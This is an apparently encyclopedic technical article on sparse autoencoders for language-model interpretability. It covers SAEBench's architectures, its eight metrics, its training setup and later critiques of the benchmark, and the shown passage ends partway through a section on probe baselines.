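# SAEBench and other benchmark suites for sparse autoencoders

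## What sparse autoencoders are and why they are hard to judge

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions, chosen from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept a person could name, such as "French text" or "a word that starts with S", so that people can read the list of active directions to see what the model represents at that moment. SAEs have been a leading tool of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, since about 2023. But nobody has a list of the concepts a language model actually uses to check a dictionary against, so benchmark suites rely on indirect tests. The standard suite is SAEBench (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025).

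### Activations, encoder and decoder

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector, a list of numbers, for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vector to compute an update, then adds the update to it. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one token and layer is called an activation. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers, an activation has 2,304 numbers.

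Those numbers are hard to interpret one at a time because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap a little. The overlap does limited harm because only a few concepts are present at any one token. On this account, an activation is a sum of a few directions out of very many, and an SAE tries to find which directions were added and in what amounts. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) adds that a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be worth having even if the superposition hypothesis were partly false.

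In its basic form an SAE has two steps. The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a longer vector $h$, and the decoder turns $h$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

The units of $h$ are the latents, and their number is the SAE's width. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so each latent is either off or positive. Column $i$ of $W_D$ is the decoder direction $d_i$ of latent $i$, which means that the output is just $b_D$ plus the sum of all $h_i d_i$. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and biases $b$ to lower the loss

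$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

where the first term is the squared reconstruction error, the second (the L1 penalty) is the sum of the latents' values, and $\lambda$ sets how much sparsity matters against accuracy.

A toy example shows the effect of both loss terms. Let the activation be $x = (3, 4)$, and let an SAE of width 3 have the decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that the encoder weights equal those directions, the encoder biases are −4, −4 and −0.5, and the decoder has no bias. The products of the encoder weights with $x$ are 3, 4 and 5. Adding the biases gives −1, 0 and 4.5, and after the ReLU only the third latent is active, so $h = (0, 0, 4.5)$. The decoder returns 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.7, 3.6). The squared error is 0.25, so with $\lambda = 1$ the loss is 4.75. The same dictionary could reproduce $x$ perfectly with $h = (3, 4, 0)$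 or $h = (0, 0, 5)$, but the losses would be higher, at 7 and 5. The L1 penalty therefore favours few active latents, as intended, but it also favours activations that are too small, an unwanted effect called shrinkage.

L0 is the average number of latents active on one token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. The SAEs in SAEBench have widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000, though most research uses L0 values between 20 and 200. At the largest width and an L0 of 100, about one latent in 650 is active on a given token.

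### The seven variants

The L1 penalty is a proxy for the number of active latents, which researchers want to limit. That number changes in whole steps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Most of the variants that SAEBench compares are different ways around this problem.

The baseline just described is the ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty. Its decoder directions must also keep a length of one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the latents' values and lengthening the directions to compensate, without making the latents any sparser.

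Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues proposed the Gated SAE, which splits the encoder into two paths. One path determines which latents fire, and the other determines how strongly they fire. The L1 penalty applies only to the first path, so it no longer shrinks the latents' activations.

P-annealing keeps the baseline's structure and changes the penalty during training. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) replace the sum of the latents' values with the sum of $h_i^p$ and gradually lower $p$ from 1 to 0.2. At $p = 1$ this is the L1 penalty, so doubling a latent's value doubles its penalty. At $p = 0.2$, doubling the value raises the penalty by only 15%, which is close to counting the latents that fire.

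TopK SAEs drop the penalty. In the version in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), the encoder keeps a fixed number of the largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero. In the toy case, with no encoder biases and only one latent kept, the SAE would leave the 5 unchanged and reproduce $x$ exactly.

Some tokens carry more information than others, so BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a whole batch rather than for each token. With a batch of 4,096 tokens and a target average of 32 latents per token, it keeps the 131,072 largest values in the batch. After training, it instead keeps values above a fixed threshold, so it can process tokens one at a time. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, found that such an SAE used a single latent on some tokens and more than 80 on others.

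JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. A value below the threshold is set to zero, and a value above it passes unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train the thresholds with a direct penalty on L0, the number of active latents. Because this count has no useful slope for training, they use an estimate of one. Researchers can't set L0 in advance with this method, so they have to try several penalty strengths and measure the L0 that each produces.

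The last variant, Matryoshka BatchTopK, addresses a different concern, that wide SAEs may split or absorb the latents for general concepts. In feature splitting, one concept's latent breaks up into several narrower latents as width grows, as when a latent for punctuation is replaced by separate ones for commas, full stops and question marks. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some of its cases because more specific latents fire on them instead. For example, a latent for female names might fire on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", which has its own latent.

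Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, counter this by training nested SAEs inside one another, like Russian dolls. They fix a series of sizes $\mathcal{M} = \{m_1 < m_2 < \dots\}$ that ends with the full width, and require the first $m_1$ latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first $m_2$, and so on. The loss adds up the errors:

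$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left\| x - \left( \sum_{i=1}^{m} h_i d_i + b_D \right) \right\|_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

There is no sparsity penalty, because the BatchTopK rule already fixes the average number of active latents. The auxiliary term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$, which TopK and BatchTopK also use, revives latents that have stopped firing. Early latents are used in every reconstruction and later ones only in the larger reconstructions, so training tends to put general concepts first and rare ones last. A latent for "Lily" will therefore usually fall outside the smallest sets. Within those sets, the female-name latent is the best one for reconstructing "Lily", so reconstruction gets worse if it doesn't fire. The drawback is that the general and specific latents now fire together, which uses two active latents where one would be enough. In tests at an L0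 of 40, reconstruction was slightly worse than with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, but there was much less absorption.

### The sparsity-fidelity trade-off and the objection to it

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how useful reconstruction is as a measure. For a given method and width, an SAE allowed to use fewer latents reconstructs less well. Researchers therefore train a method at several L0 values and plot fidelity against L0, and they count a new architecture as an improvement if its curve lies above the old ones. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still reports such curves for a new set of SAEs.

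Fidelity itself has more than one definition. The simplest is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Another, the loss recovered, puts the reconstruction back into the running model and asks how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Here $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ its loss when a vector of zeros replaces the activation. A perfect SAE scores 1. But zeros damage the model's predictions so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it scored 98.2%. They estimated that GPT-4 with that SAE in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

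A better baseline would fix that problem but not a deeper one, which Karvonen and colleagues illustrate in SAEBench with an infinitely wide SAE that has an L0 of 1. Such an SAE can have a latent for every possible direction, so for any activation, one latent points in exactly the right direction and fires at exactly the right strength to reconstruct it perfectly. No SAE can have a better sparsity-reconstruction curve. Yet this one explains nothing, because it only restates each activation as a direction and a length. Its latents represent individual activations rather than concepts that recur across many of them. Gao and colleagues had made the same point in a footnote a year earlier.

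Absorption suggests that the problem also affects real, finite SAEs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) explains why with the word "short". To represent the word's features separately, an SAE needs two active latents, one for "short" and one for "starts with S". If the "short" latent's direction also contains the "starts with S" direction, the general latent can stay off, and the SAE uses one fewer active latent with no loss of accuracy. This improves its result on the sparsity-reconstruction curve, but the "starts with S" latent no longer means what it appears to mean, because it stays off for a word that starts with S.

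Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs with the same fidelity and L0 can differ widely in how many true features they find. They made artificial 100-dimensional activations by adding up about 20 of 3,200 random directions at a time, then trained SAEs of the correct width and L0 on them. When some directions occurred far more often than others, all four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the true directions, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka each found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. SAEs on real models often explain a similar share of the variance, though higher scores might distinguish the architectures.

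The same paper also reports results for SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B with every decoder direction held close to its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). At an L0 of 160, a JumpReLU SAE under this restriction explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for one that could learn freely. A cosine similarity of 0.8 still allows a turn of about 37 degrees, so the directions were far from purely random, and freezing them completely lowered the figure to 58%. Learning the directions therefore helps, but a large enough dictionary (this one had 73,728 directions) can achieve most of the score while staying close to its random starting point.

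The curve is still useful because an SAE that loses a large part of the activation cannot fully account for it, whatever its latents mean. Karvonen and colleagues therefore call the sparsity-fidelity curve "necessary but not sufficient", and SAEBench adds tests of the latents themselves.

### Linear probes and zero ablation

Most of those tests start from concepts that people have labelled in advance, such as the topic of a news article or the profession in a biography. The labels make a linear probe possible. This is a simple classifier that takes an activation $x$ and outputs the probability that the concept is present,

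$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

with a weight vector $w$ and a bias $b$ that researchers fit to labelled examples, typically by logistic regression. Training a probe is supervised: somebody has to choose the concept and supply the labels. Training an SAE is unsupervised, and the concepts, if any, are whatever comes out. A probe on the full activation therefore shows how well a straight-line rule can read a concept at that layer, and gives a standard for the SAE to meet.

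Researchers use probes on SAEs in two ways. They can train a probe on the latents instead of the activation, often using only the $k$ latents most related to the concept (k-sparse probing). They can also take a probe trained on activations and apply it to the SAE's output $\hat{x}$, which has the same number of dimensions. In either case, high accuracy shows that the information is present in a simple form, but not that the model uses it or that only the latents under study represent the concept.

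Researchers usually test the second of these doubts with zero ablation. They set $N$ chosen latents to zero and decode, which removes each ablated latent's term $h_i d_i$ from the sum. They then check whether a probe can still read the concept from the altered output, or they put the altered vector back into the model and see how its predictions change. When Chanin and colleagues do the latter, they also add back the SAE's reconstruction error $x - \hat{x}$, so that any change in the predictions comes from the missing latents and not from the SAE's general inaccuracy.

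Karvonen and colleagues regard zero ablation as a stricter test than steering, which changes the values of latents to push the model's behaviour one way or another. Steering can work through a few important latents even if many others also carry the concept. Zero ablation removes a concept completely only if the chosen latents include all those that represent it. In the toy case, ablating the third latent removes the whole activation, leaving (0, 0). If the SAE had represented the same activation with its first two latents, ablating the first would have left (0, 4), and a probe might well still have found the concept there.

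## How SAEBench is put together

Before SAEBench, researchers had used several of these tests in separate papers and on different SAEs, which made the results hard to compare. SAEBench computes eight scores in one codebase and comes with more than 200 SAEs trained under matching conditions.

### Evaluation before SAEBench

In 2024 Gao and colleagues judged their TopK SAEs by four metrics. Downstream loss is the increase in the model's prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. For probe loss, they collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as sentiment and language identification, trained a probe on each latent alone and kept the best result for each task. Explainability is how well a simple text pattern predicts when a latent fires. Ablation sparsity is how narrowly removing one latent affects the model's next-token predictions. Wider SAEs generally did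 better on all four. Allowing more active latents improved probe loss and ablation sparsity but made the latents harder to explain, so the best L0 depended on the metric.

In the paper that introduced p-annealing, Karvonen and colleagues sought something closer to a ground truth by using models trained on transcripts of chess and Othello games. The state of the board provides a natural list of features for an SAE to find, such as "there is a knight on F3". Ordinary text has no such list, so the paper's metrics do not apply to language models.

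In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) compared SAEs with a supervised dictionary of directions on one language task. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with the right name. They labelled each sentence by its two names and their order, and computed the dictionary from these labels. The SAEs had interpretable latents for the task, but they gave less control over the model's answers than the supervised dictionary did. The drawback of this method is that someone must understand each task well enough to label everything relevant in it.

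Karvonen et al. observe in the SAEBench paper that many researchers fell back on the sparsity-fidelity curve because each evaluation method covered only one aspect of quality.

### From the beta release to the published suite

Karvonen and colleagues released a beta version of SAEBench on 10 December 2024. At that stage, all of their own SAEs were ReLU or TopK SAEs. According to the beta documentation of the *SAE Bench* software package, the team trained each one on 200 million tokens, using layers 5, 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and two layers of Pythia-70M, a small open model. For JumpReLU, the team used Gemma Scope, an existing open collection of SAEs. The Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on different data, with a different number of tokens and a different context length, and the team warned that they were not directly comparable with its own.

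A new set of SAEs, labelled "Jan 25", removed that problem by covering all seven variants with standardised training settings. It also reversed the December finding that ReLU SAEs showed less feature absorption than the newer types. After the team switched to a more recent ReLU training recipe from Anthropic, ReLU SAEs showed the most. Karvonen and colleagues believe that the earlier result came from a high share of dead latents, which never fire. If so, the low absorption was a side effect of poor training rather than a strength of the architecture.

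Version 1.0 followed in March 2025 together with a preprint, and the paper appeared that July at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). The preprint's abstract lists seven metrics and eight architectures, while the published abstract by Karvonen and colleagues lists eight metrics and seven architectures. The published numbers are correct. The preprint describes RAVEL and reports results for it, but its count of seven metrics matches a summary list that leaves out RAVEL, which was still under development in the beta.

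The maintainers later added sae-probes, a larger version of sparse probing with 113 datasets. It comes from the *SAE Probes Benchmark*, a package adapted from the code for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025). The current documentation of the *SAE Bench* package lists nine evaluations, although the count given above the list is still eight. Anyone who wants to reproduce the paper can use a separate, frozen copy of the code.

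### Eight metrics under four capabilities

Karvonen and colleagues group the metrics by four things a good SAE should do. Its individual latents should match meaningful concepts (concept detection) and be understandable to people (interpretability), its output should be close to the original activation (reconstruction), and it should represent separate concepts with separate latents (disentanglement).

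| Capability | Metric | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | Texts with labels for 35 yes-or-no tasks | Accuracy of a probe that uses only the k most relevant latents |
| Concept detection | Feature absorption | Vocabulary tokens made of English letters, and a probe for each first letter | Share of the first-letter signal carried by latents other than the main ones, subtracted from 1 so that higher is better |
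| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | 1,000 latents and texts on which they do or don't fire | Accuracy of a language model that predicts, from a written description of a latent, which texts activate it |
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | Ordinary web text | Share of the model's predictive ability that survives when the SAE's output replaces the activation |
| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Prompts about cities and Nobel laureates | Average of two rates: how often the chosen attribute changes and how often the others stay the same |
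| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Biology texts, general texts and test questions | Loss of accuracy on hazardous biology questions while accuracy on other subjects holds |
| Disentanglement | SCR | A probe trained on biased examples, and a balanced test set | Share of the probe's avoidable error that disappears when N latents are ablated |
| Disentanglement | TPP | Texts from several classes and a probe for each class | Damage to the targeted class's probe beyond the damage to the other probes |

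SAEBench introduced SCR and TPP. It also turned absorption and unlearning, which started as studies of particular phenomena, into general scores. The other four metrics were already in use.

Six of the eight metrics depend on concepts or subjects chosen in advance, such as professions, first letters or biology, so they test only the small part of an SAE related to them. Loss recovered avoids this restriction because it tests the whole reconstruction at once. Automated interpretability also needs no preselected concepts, but it samples only 1,000 latents, less than 2% of those in an SAE with 65,000.

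The developers also wanted the suite to be easy to extend, run from a single script, finish within one to two hours per SAE and give the same result every time. The *SAE Bench* documentation advises users to keep the batch size constant across all the SAEs they compare, because steps such as training a binary mask can otherwise give slightly different results.

### Loss recovered in numbers

Loss recovered is the simplest of the eight to compute. Suppose that a model's normal prediction loss is 2.0, that the loss rises to 2.4 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and that it rises to 10 when a vector of zeros does. Then

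$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0} = \frac{2.4 - 10}{2.0 - 10} = \frac{-7.6}{-8} = 0.95$$

The zeros add 8 to the loss and the SAE adds 0.4, which is 5% of 8. That damage is considerable, even though a score of 0.95 looks close to perfect. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.0 is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2.4 to choosing among about 11. An SAE with a loss of 2.2 would do half as much damage, but its score would be only slightly higher, at 0.975.

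The score depends heavily on the baseline. If a milder replacement raised the loss to 4 instead of 10, the same SAE would score (2.4 − 4) / (2.0 − 4) = 0.8. For SAEs on the same model and layer, $H_{\text{orig}}$ and $H_0$ are constant, so the baseline changes the gaps between their scores but not their order. Across models or layers the baseline can differ, so a higher score need not mean a smaller increase in loss.

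Karvonen and colleagues compute the score on 3,200 sequences of 128 tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and measure L0 on 32,000 sequences. In all their evaluations, they skip the special tokens that mark the beginning, end and padding of a text, because some existing SAEs were not trained on them.

The formula breaks down for a model with random weights, which the team used as a control. Such a model predicts about equally badly whether or not its activations are intact, so the denominator is close to zero. For that experiment they replaced the loss with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

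$$\text{KL score} = \frac{D_{\text{zero}} - D_{\text{SAE}}}{D_{\text{zero}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{zero}}$ is the divergence from the model's original predictions after zero ablation, and $D_{\text{SAE}}$ is the divergence after SAE reconstruction. A perfect reconstruction still scores 1, but the score now depends on whether the predictions stay the same rather than on whether they are accurate.

### The trained SAEs

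Karvonen and colleagues built the suite's own SAEs as a grid that combines the seven architectures, from ReLU to Matryoshka BatchTopK, with widths of 4k, 16k and 65k latents and target L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. The grid covers layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M, so a complete grid would have 7 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 252 SAEs. Architectures that depend on a sparsity penalty may miss their L0 targets, which probably explains why L0 values in the suite run up to about 1,000.

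Everything else stayed constant. The team trained each SAE on 500 million tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection, with the same learning rate and a batch size of 2,048. Every SAE received the same data in the same order, so differences between SAEs can't come from the training data. Before training, the team scaled the activations to a standard average size, which helps the same settings work across layers and models. Afterwards, they built the scaling into the SAE's weights. They also started each decoder as the transpose of its encoder, which they found important for avoiding dead latents.

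Holding these settings constant makes the comparison cleaner, but it doesn't guarantee that every architecture performs at its best, since one learning rate may suit some better than others. Training every SAE on the same number of tokens also gives the average latent in a wider SAE far fewer examples to learn from. At an L0 of 80, the average latent fires almost 10 million times during training in a 4k SAE and about 600,000 times in a 65k SAE.

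To see whether 500 million training tokens were enough, the team scored intermediate versions of the 16k ReLU and TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. On many metrics, most of the improvement came in the first 50 million tokens. Karvonen and colleagues caution that small gains in a score may still reflect large qualitative improvements, and that longer training may be worthwhile, especially for wide SAEs.

The main comparison uses only Gemma-2-2B. The metrics with labelled concepts depend on the model representing those concepts well, and the team thinks Pythia-160M may be too small for that. The comparison also uses a single layer, although the beta release had already shown that the effect of width on sparse probing differs between layers 5 and 19. The paper includes scores for Gemma Scope SAEs at several layers, with widths of up to a million latents, but these are all JumpReLU SAEs, so their scores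 can't show whether a ranking of architectures holds at other layers.

### The PCA baseline

A score means little unless one knows what a much simpler method would get. The suite's charts therefore include principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique that finds perpendicular directions in the data, starting with the one along which the data vary most. The team fitted it to 200 million activations and treated each direction as if it were a latent. With the directions as the rows of a matrix $W$ and the average activation as $\mu$, the encoder and decoder are

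$$h = W(x - \mu), \qquad \hat{x} = W^\top h + \mu$$

PCA uses as many directions as the activation has dimensions (2,304 in Gemma-2-2B), and they are perpendicular with length one. This makes $W^\top W$ the identity matrix, so PCA rotates the activation and then rotates it back. It reconstructs the activation perfectly ($\hat{x} = x$), but nearly all of its "latents" are active on every token.

PCA therefore scores best on loss recovered despite not being sparse, which is another reason to read fidelity alongside L0. PCA is a more informative baseline for the other metrics. If an SAE's latents detect a concept no better than PCA directions do, training a sparse dictionary has not helped with that concept. The comparison still favours the SAE in one respect, because a test that picks the best single latent has about 28 times as many candidates in a 65k SAE as in PCA.

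### Running time

Running every metric except RAVEL takes 65 minutes per SAE, plus 107 minutes of setup, according to the timing table of Karvonen and colleagues. These times are for 16k SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Setup includes storing model activations and training probes, and users can reuse it for further SAEs. According to the current *SAE Bench* documentation, RAVEL adds 45 minutes per SAE and 45 of setup, which raises the totals for the eight metrics to 110 and 152 minutes. Absorption is the next slowest, with 26 minutes per SAE and 33 of setup. Unlearning takes 10 and 33, and SCR 6 and 22. The remaining four each take less than ten minutes per SAE. Including sae-probes raises the documented totals to 115 and 177 minutes.

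Testing a new architecture on the eight published metrics at six L0 values therefore takes 152 + 6 × 110 = 812 minutes, or about 13.5 hours on one such card. Karvonen wrote in a comment on the beta announcement that training six 16k SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with 200 million tokens each, costs about one dollar.

### Why there is no overall score

Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine the eight results into one number. People use SAEs for different purposes, and someone who wants readable latents may care little about a small loss in reconstruction. The metrics also differ in scale and noise, so any weighting would be arbitrary and could hide the trade-offs the suite is meant to reveal.

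Averaging metrics on their original scales and averaging them after rescaling are both defensible, but they can rank SAEs differently. In an invented example, SAE A has a loss recovered of 0.99 and an SCR score of 0.20, while SAE B has 0.97 and 0.30. B has the higher plain average, 0.635 against 0.595. But suppose that loss recovered ranges only from 0.95 to 0.99 among all the SAEs tested, and SCR from 0.10 to 0.40. If each metric is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over its own range, A has the higher average, 0.67 against 0.58.

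SAEBench reports that Matryoshka SAEs are best on five of its eight metrics. Counting wins this way gives every metric the same weight and ignores the size of each win. It also makes disentanglement half of the total, because four of the eight metrics belong to that capability.

L0 also complicates comparisons, because many of the scores depend on it. A lower L0 often improves human interpretability, while a higher L0 improves reconstruction, RAVEL and TPP scores and reduces absorption. Sparse probing and SCR scores are sometimes best at intermediate values. Karvonen and colleagues consider an L0 of 50 to 150 a reasonable compromise, but they advise against testing a new method at only one value. They recommend training several SAEs with L0 values between 20 and 200, and training baselines the same way.

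Suppose that an established architecture scores 0.70 at an L0 of 40 and 0.76 at 80, and that a new one scores 0.74 at 70. The new one looks better if it is compared with the older result at 40. But a straight line between the two older results gives about 0.745 at 70, so the whole gain comes from the higher L0. It is easy to make this kind of mismatched comparison with methods that can't set L0 exactly. Testing at several L0 values also offers some protection against chance, since a lead along the entire curve is less likely to be a fluke than a lead at one point, but it doesn't measure how much a score would change if someone evaluated the same SAE again.

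## Sparse probing: detecting a concept with a few latents

If an SAE has found the concepts a model uses, one latent should be enough to tell whether a text is in French or whether a biography describes a nurse. Sparse probing tests this by training a linear probe on only the k latents most related to a labelled concept. SAEBench uses k = 1, 2 and 5. High accuracy at k = 1 is useful to people who want to interpret latents one at a time. The larger values allow for concepts that a model may spread over several latents, but Karvonen and colleagues concentrate on k = 1.

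### From text to score

In the task of detecting French, for example, the evaluation runs each text through the language model and encodes the activation at every token with the SAE. It then averages each latent's values over the tokens, so a text of any length becomes a list with one number per latent. A latent with the values 0, 3, 4 and 1 on a four-token text gets the number 2. The SAEBench team also tried taking each latent's highest value, but averaging gave slightly higher accuracy.

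The next step ranks the latents. For each latent $i$, the evaluation computes its mean entry over the French training texts, $\bar{z}_i^{+}$, and over the other training texts, $\bar{z}_i^{-}$. It keeps the k latents with the largest difference

$$\Delta_i = \left| \bar{z}_i^{+} - \bar{z}_i^{-} \right|$$

In an invented example with four latents, the ranking might look like this:

| Latent fires on | Mean on French texts | Mean on other texts | Difference |
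|---|---|---|---|
| French words | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Accented letters | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Common English words | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Almost everything | 6.0 | 5.9 | 0.1 |

At k = 1 the probe uses only the first latent, and at k = 2 it also uses the second. A higher k could add the latent for English words, because its inactivity is also evidence.

Finally, the evaluation fits a logistic regression to the chosen latents and measures its accuracy on held-out texts. With one latent of value $a$, the fitted probe might be $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(4a - 4)})$, which classifies a text as French when $a$ is above 1. If 470 of 500 French test texts lie above that threshold and 480 of 500 other texts lie below it, the accuracy is 950/1,000, or 0.95. The SAE's score is its average accuracy over all tasks.

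Ranking latents by difference of means avoids testing every possible set, which would be infeasible because an SAE with 65,000 latents has about 10²² sets of five. But the ranking scores each latent separately, so it may pick two that carry the same information when a lower-ranked one would have added more. It also favours latents with large values. A latent that averages 10 on French and 8 elsewhere outranks one that averages 1 on French and 0 elsewhere, although the second might separate the texts perfectly.

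### The 35 tasks

SAEBench draws its tasks from five public datasets. Bias in Bios contains short biographies labelled by profession, and Europarl contains proceedings of the European Parliament in several languages. The others are Amazon reviews labelled by product category and by sentiment, GitHub source files labelled by programming language, and AG News articles labelled by topic. Each task sets one class against the rest of its group, such as French against the other languages. Groups have up to five classes, and the team kept positive examples to at least 20% of each task.

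Each of the 35 tasks has 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples, truncated to 128 tokens. For source files, the team skips the first 150 characters, which often contain a licence notice that might reveal the language. If the true accuracy is 0.85, the standard error from sampling test examples is about 0.011 on one task and would be about 0.002 for the average over 35 independent tasks. However, the tasks are not independent, because several share a dataset. These standard errors also exclude variation from the training sample, which can change which latent ranks first.

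### Origins in the study of neurons

Before sparse probing was used on SAEs, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained k-sparse probes on individual neurons. They searched seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 features, from parts of speech to programming languages. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed to respond to a single context, such as Python code. In the early layers, many features appeared only in combinations of neurons, each of which responded to many unrelated things. They also compared several ways of choosing neurons, including an exact search that is practical only for small k. Karvonen and colleagues adopted the difference of means because it performed about as well as more complex methods in that comparison.

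Gurnee and colleagues warned that the negative examples determine what a probe can show. If the concept is "politician", a neuron for people in general will score well when the negatives are random words, and a neuron for anything political will score well when they are the names of other people. Averaging over tokens causes a similar ambiguity. A latent that fires only on French nouns has a higher average on French texts than on other texts, so it can look like a latent for French in general.

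For this reason they looked at two kinds of error separately. A probe that is usually right when it labels a text French, but misses many French texts, may rely on something narrower than French. One that finds nearly all the French texts but also labels many others French may rely on something broader, or on a neuron with several meanings. SAEBench's accuracy score combines the two errors, so it can't be used to tell which problem an SAE has.

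Gao and colleagues applied the idea to SAE latents with their probe loss, which tests every latent instead of ranking them first and so requires many more probes. The results improved during SAE training even though that training uses no labels, which is some evidence that the measure reflects real progress. But they conceded that it depends on "strong assumptions about what kinds of features are natural". Karvonen and colleagues also quote them as saying, "Our probe based metric is quite noisy".

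### What sae-probes changes

The later version, sae-probes, raises the number of tasks from 35 to 113. The additions go beyond topics and languages. Some require recognising a compound term such as "living room" or "blood pressure", and others require judging whether a historical figure was a politician, whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one statement follows from another. Seven tasks come from SAEBench.

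Logistic regression can fit chance patterns in the training data, and an L1 penalty on the probe's weights limits this by pushing weak ones to zero. The best penalty strength differs between tasks, and cross-validation finds it by training the probe at several strengths on part of the data and keeping the one that works best on the rest.

In the audit *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), one of SAEBench's authors, says that the extra tasks reduce noise from the choice of datasets and that cross-validation makes the score depend less on the probe's settings. If errors on different tasks were independent, going from 35 to 113 tasks would reduce the error of the average by about 44%. The real gain may differ because sae-probes also contains families of similar tasks, including 21 on compound terms. Cross-validation probably matters less at k = 1, where there is only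 one weight to regularise.

Chanin ran both versions on four public SAEs, with these average accuracies:

| SAE | Standard, k = 1 | Standard, k = 5 | sae-probes, k = 1 | sae-probes, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 65k latents | 0.722 | 0.852 | 0.763 | 0.800 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16k latents | 0.756 | 0.871 | 0.763 | 0.806 |
| GPT-2 Small, 32k latents | 0.700 | 0.822 | 0.690 | 0.724 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32k latents | 0.782 | 0.869 | 0.742 | 0.785 |

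Going from one latent to five raises the score by 0.09 to 0.13 in the standard version, but by only 0.03 to 0.04 in sae-probes. One likely reason is that the larger set of concepts in sae-probes includes some, such as logical entailment, that a few latents can't capture. The two versions can also lead to different conclusions about the same SAEs. At k = 1, the narrower Gemma SAE scores 0.034 higher than the wider one in the standard version, but the two tie in sae-probes. Each figure is an average over five runs with different random seeds, so seed noise is unlikely to explain the gap. Chanin judged sae-probes the most reliable of the metrics he tested, though it also did poorly at separating variants of one architecture.

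The larger version costs little more to run, at 5 minutes per SAE instead of 3, according to the *SAE Bench* documentation.

### Do SAE probes improve on ordinary probes?

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled the 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* to test whether SAE probes add anything for someone who already has ordinary probes. They expected a benefit when labels are few or poor, because a probe on the full activation can then fit spurious patterns in the data, while a probe limited to a few meaningful latents has fewer ways to do so.

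They worked mainly with layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where the ordinary probes did best, and with Gemma Scope SAEs of 16,000, 131,000 and one million latents. Their SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents, many more than in SAEBench, and used their activations on only the last token of each text. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

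The baselines were five standard methods applied to the activations: logistic regression, logistic regression after PCA, nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar training examples), XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees) and a small neural network. The settings for each method were chosen from ten combinations.

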